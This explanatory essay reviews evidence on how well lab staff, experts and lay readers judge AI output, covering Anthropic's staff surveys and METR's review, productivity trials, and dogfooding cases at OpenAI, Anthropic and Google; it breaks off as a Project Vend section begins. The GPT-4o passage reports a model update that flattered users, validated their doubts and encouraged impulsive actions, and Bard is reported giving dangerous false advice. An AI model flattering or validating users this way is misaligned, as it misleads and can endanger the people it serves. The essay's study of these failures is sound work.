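### Judges who think they know the subject

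One study seems to suggest that knowledge of a subject barely helps people judge whether AI answers are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people to read AI answers with explanations and estimate the chance that each was correct. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions ranging from high school to professional level, and others saw trivia questions.

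The researchers used a statistic called the AUC to measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With the models' usual explanations, participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

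Longer explanations made people more confident but not better judges. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they were given only the answer and how sure the model was. People who feel reassured by the detail in a chatbot's answer may be making the same mistake.

At the end of the study, participants estimated how well they would do on similar questions in each topic. For the multiple-choice questions that GPT-3.5 had answered, Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who expected to get more than half right with those who expected to do worse. The AUC was 0.600 for the more confident group and 0.579 for the other, and a statistical test gave no evidence of a real difference. The researchers found no effect of self-rated knowledge with Google's PaLM 2 either.

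This is contrary evidence only if self-rated knowledge is a fair stand-in for professional expertise, and here it probably isn't. Participants counted as knowledgeable if they expected to score above 50% on questions where guessing would score 25%. A physics teacher would expect to score far higher than 50% on high-school physics. The researchers also had no unaided test scores to check these estimates against, and their other results suggest that few participants knew much. After seeing GPT-3.5's answers, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Steyvers and colleagues also conclude that the participants lacked specialised knowledge.

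The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a pharmacist can spot a wrong dose, and is more relevant to an engineer who has read a lot about medicine and feels able to judge. That engineer may be able to, but these results give no reason to rely on the feeling. To find out which staff can judge medical answers, a lab would do better to check their qualifications or give them a short test on answers with known errors than to ask them.

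### Readers of literary fiction

Fiction has no reference answers, so researchers can only compare preferences and see whether judges agree. In 2023, experts rated stories by the best-known chatbots poorly. For *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) recruited ten creative writing experts, but no lay judges, to assess 48 short stories on 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as originality. Stories by professional authors passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the averages for AI stories ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 30% for Claude 1.3.

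A later experiment used both expert and lay readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers from leading US creative writing programmes and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The expert readers were 28 writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the standard advanced degree in the field, who had also written the human passages but never judged their own. The lay readers were 516 people with a college education. Both groups compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which.

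The models first worked from a prompt with instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of individual authors, and repeated the comparison. They reported the results as odds ratios, which can sound more dramatic than they are, so the table converts them into the share of comparisons that the AI passage won.

| AI passage preferred | MFA readers | Lay readers |
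| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted AI, match to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted AI, quality of writing | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI, match to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality of writing | 58% | 70% |

Lay and expert readers reached opposite verdicts on the quality of prompted AI writing. Lab staff who shared the lay readers' taste would have concluded that the model already wrote better than trained writers, while the trained writers clearly preferred each other's work. Lay readers' agreement with one another about quality was also barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA readers. One staff member's love of a story is therefore almost no evidence that the next reader will love it. The experts' agreement may partly reflect similar training, but it shows that they were responding to something consistent.

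Software for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, MFA readers were much less likely to choose passages that the software could easily detect, and the density of clichés and similar features of style seems to explain about 16% of this effect. Lay readers didn't penalise detectable passages.

The experts changed their verdict when the writing changed, so a fixed prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain their earlier verdict. Fine-tuning raised the AI's share on quality by 31 points among MFA readers and 13 points among lay readers. A lab relying on lay readers would have noticed an improvement, but not that it had fixed what trained writers disliked most. The texts were short imitations of existing authors, so the results may not extend to whole novels or a new style.

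### Applying the results to lab staff

None of these experiments was designed to test AI lab employees. The lay judges are the closest group, but lab staff differ from online volunteers in ways that could affect their judgments.

Staff at AI labs have read far more AI text than most people. An engineer who sees the same stock phrases every day might notice clichés that the lay readers of fiction accepted, even without literary training. Staff may also check citations first because they know a model tends to invent them. Neither habit would help much with an error that doesn't follow a familiar pattern, such as a dose that is wrong only for patients with weak kidneys.

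Staff also have more time than the three or ten minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed, and they can ask follow-up questions. The experiments mostly used single answers to questions the researchers chose, so they can't show how much a week of conversation would help. The dot-guessing experiments suggested that extra time may not help people much if they never learn the right answers.

Knowing the source could also affect judgments. The physicians who knew that an AI had written the medical answers judged them more harshly than those who didn't. Employees always know that the model is their company's, which could make them harsher or more generous.

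A lab could test fairly cheaply whether its engineers judge medical answers more like doctors or more like the public. It could take answers that a panel of physicians has already checked, some with known errors, remove any sign of which model wrote them, and give them to its own engineers, practising doctors and members of the public. Each group's detection rate would be the share of wrong answers it rejected, and its false-alarm rate would be the share of right answers it rejected. With 50 independent judgments of wrong answers, a detection rate of about 20% would have a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. That is imprecise, but enough to tell which group the engineers resemble more.

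## What surveys of lab staff can establish

A lab can avoid part of this problem by asking employees about their own work, because AI researchers are both experts in AI research and the intended users of any model that helps with it. In February 2026, Anthropic used such a survey as formal evidence about the danger of its model Claude Opus 4.6. An outside organisation then reviewed the survey in detail, which makes it the best-documented case of its kind.

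One danger described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that AI could automate research in key fields such as robotics, energy, cyberwarfare and AI itself. Progress might then become fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or people might lose control of the technology. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 as very low because it believed the model couldn't yet automate this research.

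Automated tests could no longer support that belief. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of AI research, according to the model's system card. In one test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, well past the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, and called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

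### Sixteen answers

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, if engineers improved its tools and the software around it. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The Risk Report stated that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

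METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found several problems with the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One was that the lowest probability researchers could choose was "<50% chance", so a researcher who thought the chance was 1% and another who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. If all 16 had put it at 40%, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely", though a 40% chance is hardly a basis for calling a risk very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

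The follow-up could also lower, but not raise, the number of respondents who thought the model might qualify, because Anthropic contacted only the five who had said so. Suppose one respondent in five had misread the question, whatever their answer. If Anthropic had contacted everyone, about one of the five would have switched to "unlikely" and about two of the other eleven would have switched away from it, leaving a total of roughly six. Contacting only the five would have left about four. METR rated this a minor issue. From the summaries it saw, it had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

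After the follow-up, fifteen people had answered "no". The remaining person, one of the five, never directly said that the chance was below 50%, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no" too. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The survey's wording may have influenced respondents too. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a higher tier of Anthropic's safety levels, and its first line described employees' answers as a main input into whether the model belonged there. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". A modest assessment of the model was the convenient one for the company, since a model that crossed the threshold would bring more safety obligations. This is the opposite of the usual worry that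 employees will overpraise their company's product. There is no evidence that anyone adjusted an answer to avoid those obligations.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the Risk Report alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a key field. The survey therefore did little to establish that the risk was very low. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, but let it appear without published redactions.

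The staff's comments were more informative than their votes. Staff reported that the model missed the consequences of changes that software tests didn't cover, had trouble revising a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. Researchers can observe such failures in their own work, without having to forecast anything.

### From AI research to other fields

The Risk Report was about research in any key field, but the survey was only about AI research. Anthropic connected the two by calling AI research the field it understood best and using it as an "early proxy" for the others. The argument goes roughly like this:

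1. Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level AI researcher.
2. AI will be able to automate AI research before it can automate research in other key fields.
3. So Opus 4.6 can't automate research in those fields either.

Anthropic's staff are well placed to judge the first step, but the second compares different fields, and knowing one of them very well isn't enough for that. METR thought the second step was probably correct but asked for an explicit argument. It suggested comparing models with human experts in several fields, running trials of how much AI helps in each, or asking experts what happened when they tried to automate their own work. METR hadn't investigated the question deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

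It is reasonable to expect AI research to come first, because most of it happens on computers, a program can check many of the results, and AI companies have a strong incentive to make their models good at it. A biologist, by contrast, may have to wait days for cells to grow.

But different fields need different abilities. Anthropic's staff thought Opus 4.6 fell short mainly because it couldn't manage ambiguous week-long projects or weigh the organisation's priorities. A field with narrower, easily checked tasks might not need either ability. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic also judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Someone who knew only how well it did research would probably have underestimated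 its hacking ability, although it had not automated cyberwarfare research and it failed an outside test that simulated an industrial control network.

Progress in one field may not carry over to another. Opus 4.6 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in many tests of AI research, yet biologists who used it to plan how to reconstruct a virus scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.61 for a group using Opus 4.5. The gains in AI research hadn't produced an obvious gain in virology, though this doesn't show that the newer model was worse at it, because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three.

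Even if the proxy is sound, it can predict failure in other fields but not success. If models are best at AI research, one that fails at it will probably fail at cardiology too, but one that succeeds may still fail at cardiology. An engineer who finds a model brilliant at running experiments and concludes that its medical advice must be good has reversed Anthropic's argument. The more confident we are that models are best at AI research, the less we can learn about the model's medical ability from that engineer's experience.

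### A fourfold gain in productivity

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about the same threshold. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as had happened in February, but this time it didn't talk to them.

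Before any follow-up, five of 16 people (31%) thought Opus 4.6 might qualify, and five of 18 (28%) thought Mythos Preview might. Anthropic described the newer model as a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, but these answers show no such leap. With so few respondents, the survey could have missed a large change in the real share. People may also have come to expect more of an entry-level researcher as the models improved.

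Anthropic separately asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. For Opus 4.6, the answers had ranged from a 30% increase to a 700% increase, with a median of 100%, or a doubling.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that nobody outside Anthropic can tell which of several things a fourfold productivity gain means. It might mean that AI is as useful as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. It might mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth less because people have to coordinate. Or it might mean only that last week's work, including tasks nobody would have bothered to do by hand, would have taken four times as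 long without AI.

Even an accurate answer about individual tasks can give the wrong impression of a whole job. If AI makes half of someone's work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, a 40-hour week shrinks to 25 hours (20 + 20/4), so the work as a whole is 1.6 times as fast. Redwood's low-confidence guess for Anthropic, using the strictest definition, was about 1.55 times.

The definition of "productivity" matters for safety. Redwood assumes that the pace of AI research depends on both labour and computing power, so making researchers L times as fast multiplies that pace by L^0.55. Researchers working four times as fast would therefore speed up research by a factor of about 2.15. Redwood also assumes that research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. That is close to the doubling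 that Anthropic treats as a danger threshold. By the same calculation, a doubling would require researchers to work at about 5.3 times their normal speed, whereas Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. The two estimates are far apart, perhaps partly because they use "productivity" to mean different things.

Redwood wanted Anthropic to publish the exact survey question and how long people spent answering it, and ideally to let an outside group run the survey. It also preferred responses from employees who had thought carefully about the definitions to a representative sample. Anthropic had instead moved towards a more representative sample with Opus 4.6. It had already included an internal survey in the system card for Opus 4.5, but earlier surveys concentrated on heavy users, whose jobs might be unusually easy to automate. People who rarely use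 a model, though, may know little about it.

### When experts misjudge their own speed

More fundamentally, people may not know how much AI helps them, even in their own field. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers believed it was saving them around a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

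These people were experts doing familiar work, and they could see whether their code ran, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. To answer a survey about productivity, people have to compare their work with AI to the same work without it, and expertise in programming doesn't provide that comparison.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both margins of error included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because some of the keenest AI users wouldn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished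 none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven METR staff working with Claude Code. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking about the value of their work as well as its speed. Someone might, for example, use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that wouldn't have been worth the time to build by hand. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, according to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*.

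The table also includes Anthropic (2025), a study of the company's own engineers and researchers. For comparison, the table shows all the results as multiples, where 1 means AI made no difference.

| Who and when | Kind of evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 Anthropic staff, August 2025 | Own estimate of productivity | 1.5 on average |
| 16 Anthropic staff, Opus 4.6 | Own estimate of productivity | 2 (median) |
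| Anthropic technical staff, Mythos Preview | Own estimate of productivity | About 4 (geometric mean) |
| 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Own estimate of speed | 3 (median) |
| The same 349 workers | Own estimate of value | 1.4 to 2 (median) |
| 7 METR staff, January 2026 | Time saved on tasks done with AI, from transcripts | 1.5 to 13 |
| Open-source developers, early 2025 | Randomised trial, speed | 0.84 |
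| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | Randomised trial, speed | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | Randomised trial, speed | 1.04 |

The models and the people differ from row to row, so the gaps don't measure how much people exaggerate. But the 349 workers gave very different answers about speed and value, and a report of "productivity" could reflect either. METR's analyst considers the transcript figures a soft upper limit on the real benefit, because people choose to use AI on the tasks where it helps most.

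Anthropic can reasonably defend its staff's estimates. METR's early trial used large, complex projects that the developers knew very well, and Anthropic's employees said they tend not to give Claude that kind of work, so they may gain more by choosing their tasks well. The number of code changes each engineer merged per day also rose by 67% when Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code. That supports a real increase in output, though the value of the work may not have risen in proportion.

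### Staff working outside their own expertise

Anthropic's study is useful here mainly for its account of what employees did in areas they didn't know well. The company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. This work often fell outside their core skills. Engineers who normally worked on servers and databases built user interfaces, and researchers made interactive charts.

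One engineer built a complex interface that surprised the company's designers. The engineer told them that Claude had done it, and thought the result was far better than working alone would have produced. That is a low standard, because a person who can't design an interface will be impressed by a competent one, just as someone who knows no law may be impressed by an ordinary contract. The designers' reaction is better evidence, because they knew what good work looked like.

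Some staff preferred to use Claude for unfamiliar tasks, while others used it only where they could check its answers. One person said Claude made up well for their limited knowledge of Git and Linux. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. According to the study, only someone with experience and judgment would have recognised the problem. A colleague from another team might have reported the same proposal as a success.

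Most of the surveyed staff were still working on software, so they could run the result to see whether it worked. They also tended to delegate tasks that were low-stakes or easy to check, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. A staff trial of legal or medical advice has few of these protections. Some employees also worried that relying on Claude would erode the skills they needed to supervise it, which would lead them to catch a smaller share of its errors over time.

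The study probably attracted people with strong opinions about Claude. Half of the responses came from posts on internal message channels. Anthropic also contacted employees directly, but only 31% of them replied. The responses weren't anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated the benefits.

### Impressions in a system card

The Mythos Preview card was Anthropic's first to include a section called "Impressions". The company wasn't releasing the model to the public, so people couldn't judge its character by talking to it. Instead, staff in various roles contributed observations and examples of its writing.

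Anthropic asked readers to treat these as "illustrative, rather than as evidence which weighs for or against the formal evaluations". It added that even confident statements in the section depended on who was talking to the model and might not hold elsewhere.

The warning is appropriate, because the section mixes different kinds of judgment. Reliability engineers, who keep Anthropic's services running, were judging work in their own field when they wrote that the model often mistook correlation for causation and that they couldn't leave it alone with a live system. Other employees found its personal advice as good as a trusted friend's. They could tell whether the advice felt warm, but finding out whether it was wise might take months. The section also includes a complete short story that an employee requested. Readers may well enjoy it, but in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, lay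 readers also enjoyed the AI passages that trained writers rejected.

Part of the section reports staff views less directly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to internal discussions about itself, asked it to describe its own behaviour, and then summarised the answers. One finding was that users considered the model opinionated and willing to stand its ground. Anthropic warns in the card that the model tends to tell "overly crisp stories", so a reader can't easily tell how much of this finding comes from the model's neat phrasing rather than from what employees often said.

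The day after publishing the card, Anthropic removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had mistakenly attributed to Mythos Preview. If a passage from the older model can pass as typical of the new one, a few striking excerpts are weak evidence of how the two models differ. One mix-up doesn't discredit the section, though, and Anthropic disclosed the correction.

### Evidence in place of the survey

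Anthropic's main reason for believing that Mythos Preview couldn't automate AI research was its experience of using the model every day, whereas previously it had been the survey. The official responsible for applying its safety policy had talked to employees, watched how research was going and concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing them. Anthropic called this an informed judgment but admitted that its basis was hard to show to outsiders.

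Anthropic published some examples to make up for this. In one, an employee asked the model for a tutorial on adapting code to a different kind of chip and found four factual errors, even after asking it to check its facts. The tutorial's main point was also irrelevant to the systems Anthropic used, which someone unfamiliar with them could easily have missed. In another, the model correctly told an employee that Anthropic's own software would accept two user messages in a row, then confidently took this back. The employee asked it to run a test, which showed that the first answer was right. These examples show that the model made such mistakes, but not how often.

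Anthropic also began to track its models' scores across hundreds of benchmarks. If AI were speeding up AI research, the scores should start to rise faster. Their rate of improvement did increase, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on where Anthropic divided the timeline. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a model, but it doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration. Anthropic therefore interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that humans deserved the credit.

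In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic employees made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had already worked out. The employees were experts describing research in their own field, and their first impressions were still too favourable. Anthropic noted that it had followed up only positive claims, so it might have missed contributions that people underrated.

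By August 2026 Anthropic's assessment had changed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in its new Risk Report, the company said AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Claude was also writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products. That share is easy to count but, like the number of merged changes, it doesn't measure how good the code is or how much it advances research.

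Outside checks may become harder. METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because the public had been using the model for months. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release. Outsiders will have no public use of such a model to compare with what the staff say. TheZvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also notes that the trust with the authority to request an external review of the August report had not done so.

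## What staff noticed and missed inside the labs

Outsiders can sometimes check a lab staff's opinion of a product against what happened after its release. Four cases from 2023 to 2026 allow this, because the company or its employees revealed what staff tried, what they concluded and what the company then decided.

### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the strongest case for dogfooding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, and their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes how the company chose the update. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to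 it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. The team thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and its praise for users was over the top.

Accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. If the Times is right, the testers understood the fault better than OpenAI's account suggests, and the main mistake was the decision to launch.

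OpenAI weighed this unease against good test scores and happy users, and launched the update. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that a lab has hundreds of signals to check before such a release. Researchers are used to trusting what they can measure, and new models often seem a little strange, so testers may wonder whether they are imagining a problem.

Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI finished the launch on a Friday and had decided by Sunday to withdraw the update. It said the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

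The good A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings. A model trained to please users will probably do well in a test of whether it pleases them, even if its advice is bad. OpenAI also had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The testers were the only ones who noticed the problem.

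Even so, one correct warning doesn't show how much weight such warnings deserve, because that also depends on how often testers express unease about good updates. Suppose one update in five is bad, and testers express unease about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. A warning then raises the probability that an update is bad from 20% to 40%. This would justify a delay and a closer look, though most of those updates would still be fine. If testers expressed unease about only 5% of good updates, the probability would rise to 80%. OpenAI hasn't published such figures, and it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so it had little history to calculate them from.

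The testers may also have missed the same fault in an earlier version. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions testers objecting to GG. If none did, they may have noticed a sudden change in tone more easily than a gradual one, perhaps because they compared each version with the last.

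Tone was only part of the problem. If a user wrote that they hadn't slept for four days and had found a secret pattern in the news, a model designer might find an enthusiastic reply embarrassing, while a psychiatrist might recognise possible mania and consider the reply dangerous. Both would dislike it, but the psychiatrist would give the company a much stronger reason to delay the launch. The testers were model designers, and neither account mentions a clinician judging the advice. OpenAI acknowledged that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus.

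The Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and the reporting doesn't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. But validation can be a more serious problem than an annoying style.

Clinicians later gave more specific assessments, which a lab can do more with than a report that the model feels off. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared GPT-4o with its replacement, GPT-5. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to each condition, but couldn't recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

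After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give spot checks more weight and to block launches over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let interested users try some updates before launch.

### Claude Code and the faults staff didn't encounter

Anthropic's engineers are domain experts and intended users of Claude Code, yet three faults reached customers in March and April 2026. Anthropic later explained how staff had missed them.

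The first was a misjudgment about what customers wanted. At high effort, the model in Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests showed that medium effort was much faster for most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so Anthropic made it the default on 4 March. Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent and that they would rather have high effort as the default and lower it for simple tasks. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

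The second was a bug that staff had little chance of encountering. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made each change. Anthropic also caches recent conversations to make the next request cheaper, but drops them from the cache after a period of inactivity. On 26 March, it tried to make resuming a session cheaper after more than an hour of inactivity by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user came back. The bug repeated the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session.

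The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic thinks the repeated deletions also prevented the cache from working properly, which would explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

This change had passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and dogfooding. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so an engineer who started a new session for each task would never have seen it. An experiment in Anthropic's internal version also changed how messages queued, which made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested builds meant for customers. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

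Anthropic's promise to have more staff use the exact public build is sensible, but it might not have been enough here, because the bug could go unnoticed in that build too. Staff would have had to use it as customers did, including leaving a session open over lunch and coming back to it. Code review might also have helped. When Anthropic later gave its models the faulty code and the related code they needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug, though Opus 4.6 didn't.

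In the earlier formula, (1 − ps)^n, the engineers' detection rate s may have been high, but p, the share of their own sessions with the fault, was close to zero. They would therefore have noticed no fault, however expert they were.

The third fault was probably too small for any one person to notice. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing revealed no problem, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

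Suppose a model completed 70% of tasks before such a change and 67% afterwards. By a standard calculation, someone testing each version on a separate sample of tasks would need about 3,750 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An automated evaluation can run that many, but an engineer who does a few dozen tasks a week can't distinguish a drop of three percentage points from bad luck.

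Customers were reporting much worse problems. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an AI executive at the chip company AMD, who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec said that a team there had measured a 47% drop in code quality. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's 3%, which was the effect of one fault on one evaluation, because the two measures may have little in common. According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

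Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Anthropic said users made the fixes possible by sending reports or posting examples it could reproduce.

Three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's models made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025, according to a company explanation quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

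Staff knew the field and still missed these faults, so better programmers wouldn't necessarily have caught them. The same could happen in a specialised field. If a lab hired a pharmacist to try its medical model every day, but the internal version searched a better drug database than the public one, the pharmacist could correctly approve answers that customers would not receive.

### Google Bard and the warnings before launch

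In early 2023 Google asked its staff to try Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, before its public release. Chief executive Sundar Pichai wanted them to spend two to four hours helping to improve it, according to Goodwin's *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot*. Futurism, citing Bloomberg, reports that Google asked about 80,000 employees. Prabhakar Raghavan, who led Google's search business, called the exercise "the dogfood" in an email quoted in 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers*. The exercise was meant partly to train the model and test how many users it could handle.

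Google asked employees to rewrite Bard's wrong answers on topics that they "understand well". It told them to give any legal, medical or financial advice a thumbs-down rather than try to correct it. This was a sensible precaution, but employees still had to decide which other topics they understood well. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who thought they knew more were hardly better at spotting wrong answers.

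Many of the surviving comments are harsh. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, quotes one employee who called Bard "a pathological liar" and another who found it "cringe-worthy". Someone who asked Bard how to land a plane said it regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

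It isn't clear whether these employees could fly or dive, but a confirmed error counts as evidence no matter who finds it. Google could have asked a pilot and a diving instructor to check the answers, which would have taken only a few minutes.

In February an employee wrote to colleagues, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. In March, members of Google's responsible innovation group concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, overruled the evaluation. Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with further training,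 stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

Google opened Bard to the public in March. A few weeks later, Fortune (2023) reported on a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online misinformation. Its researchers got Bard to produce false narratives on 78 of 100 topics, with no warning that the information might be false or disputed. They were trying to get misinformation, so 78% isn't an estimate of how often Bard misled ordinary users. The result fits the complaint that Bard readily made false statements, but it isn't evidence about the advice on planes and diving.

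Bloomberg's sources also disagreed with one another. Some thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. That could be true even if Bard was often wrong, since its competitors made things up too. The quotations come from internal screenshots and interviews with 18 current and former workers, so we can't infer from them what most staff thought.

Still, staff clearly don't always praise their employer's product. Google's staff raised objections, but its leaders gave more weight to competition from ChatGPT. They had declared a "code red" and decided that the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if Google called it an experiment. A staff trial can uncover serious faults without affecting the release.

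### A shop in the office and a shop in a newsroom

The first part of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with Anthropic's own staff as customers. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The model, called Claudius, set prices, found suppliers and took requests from customers.

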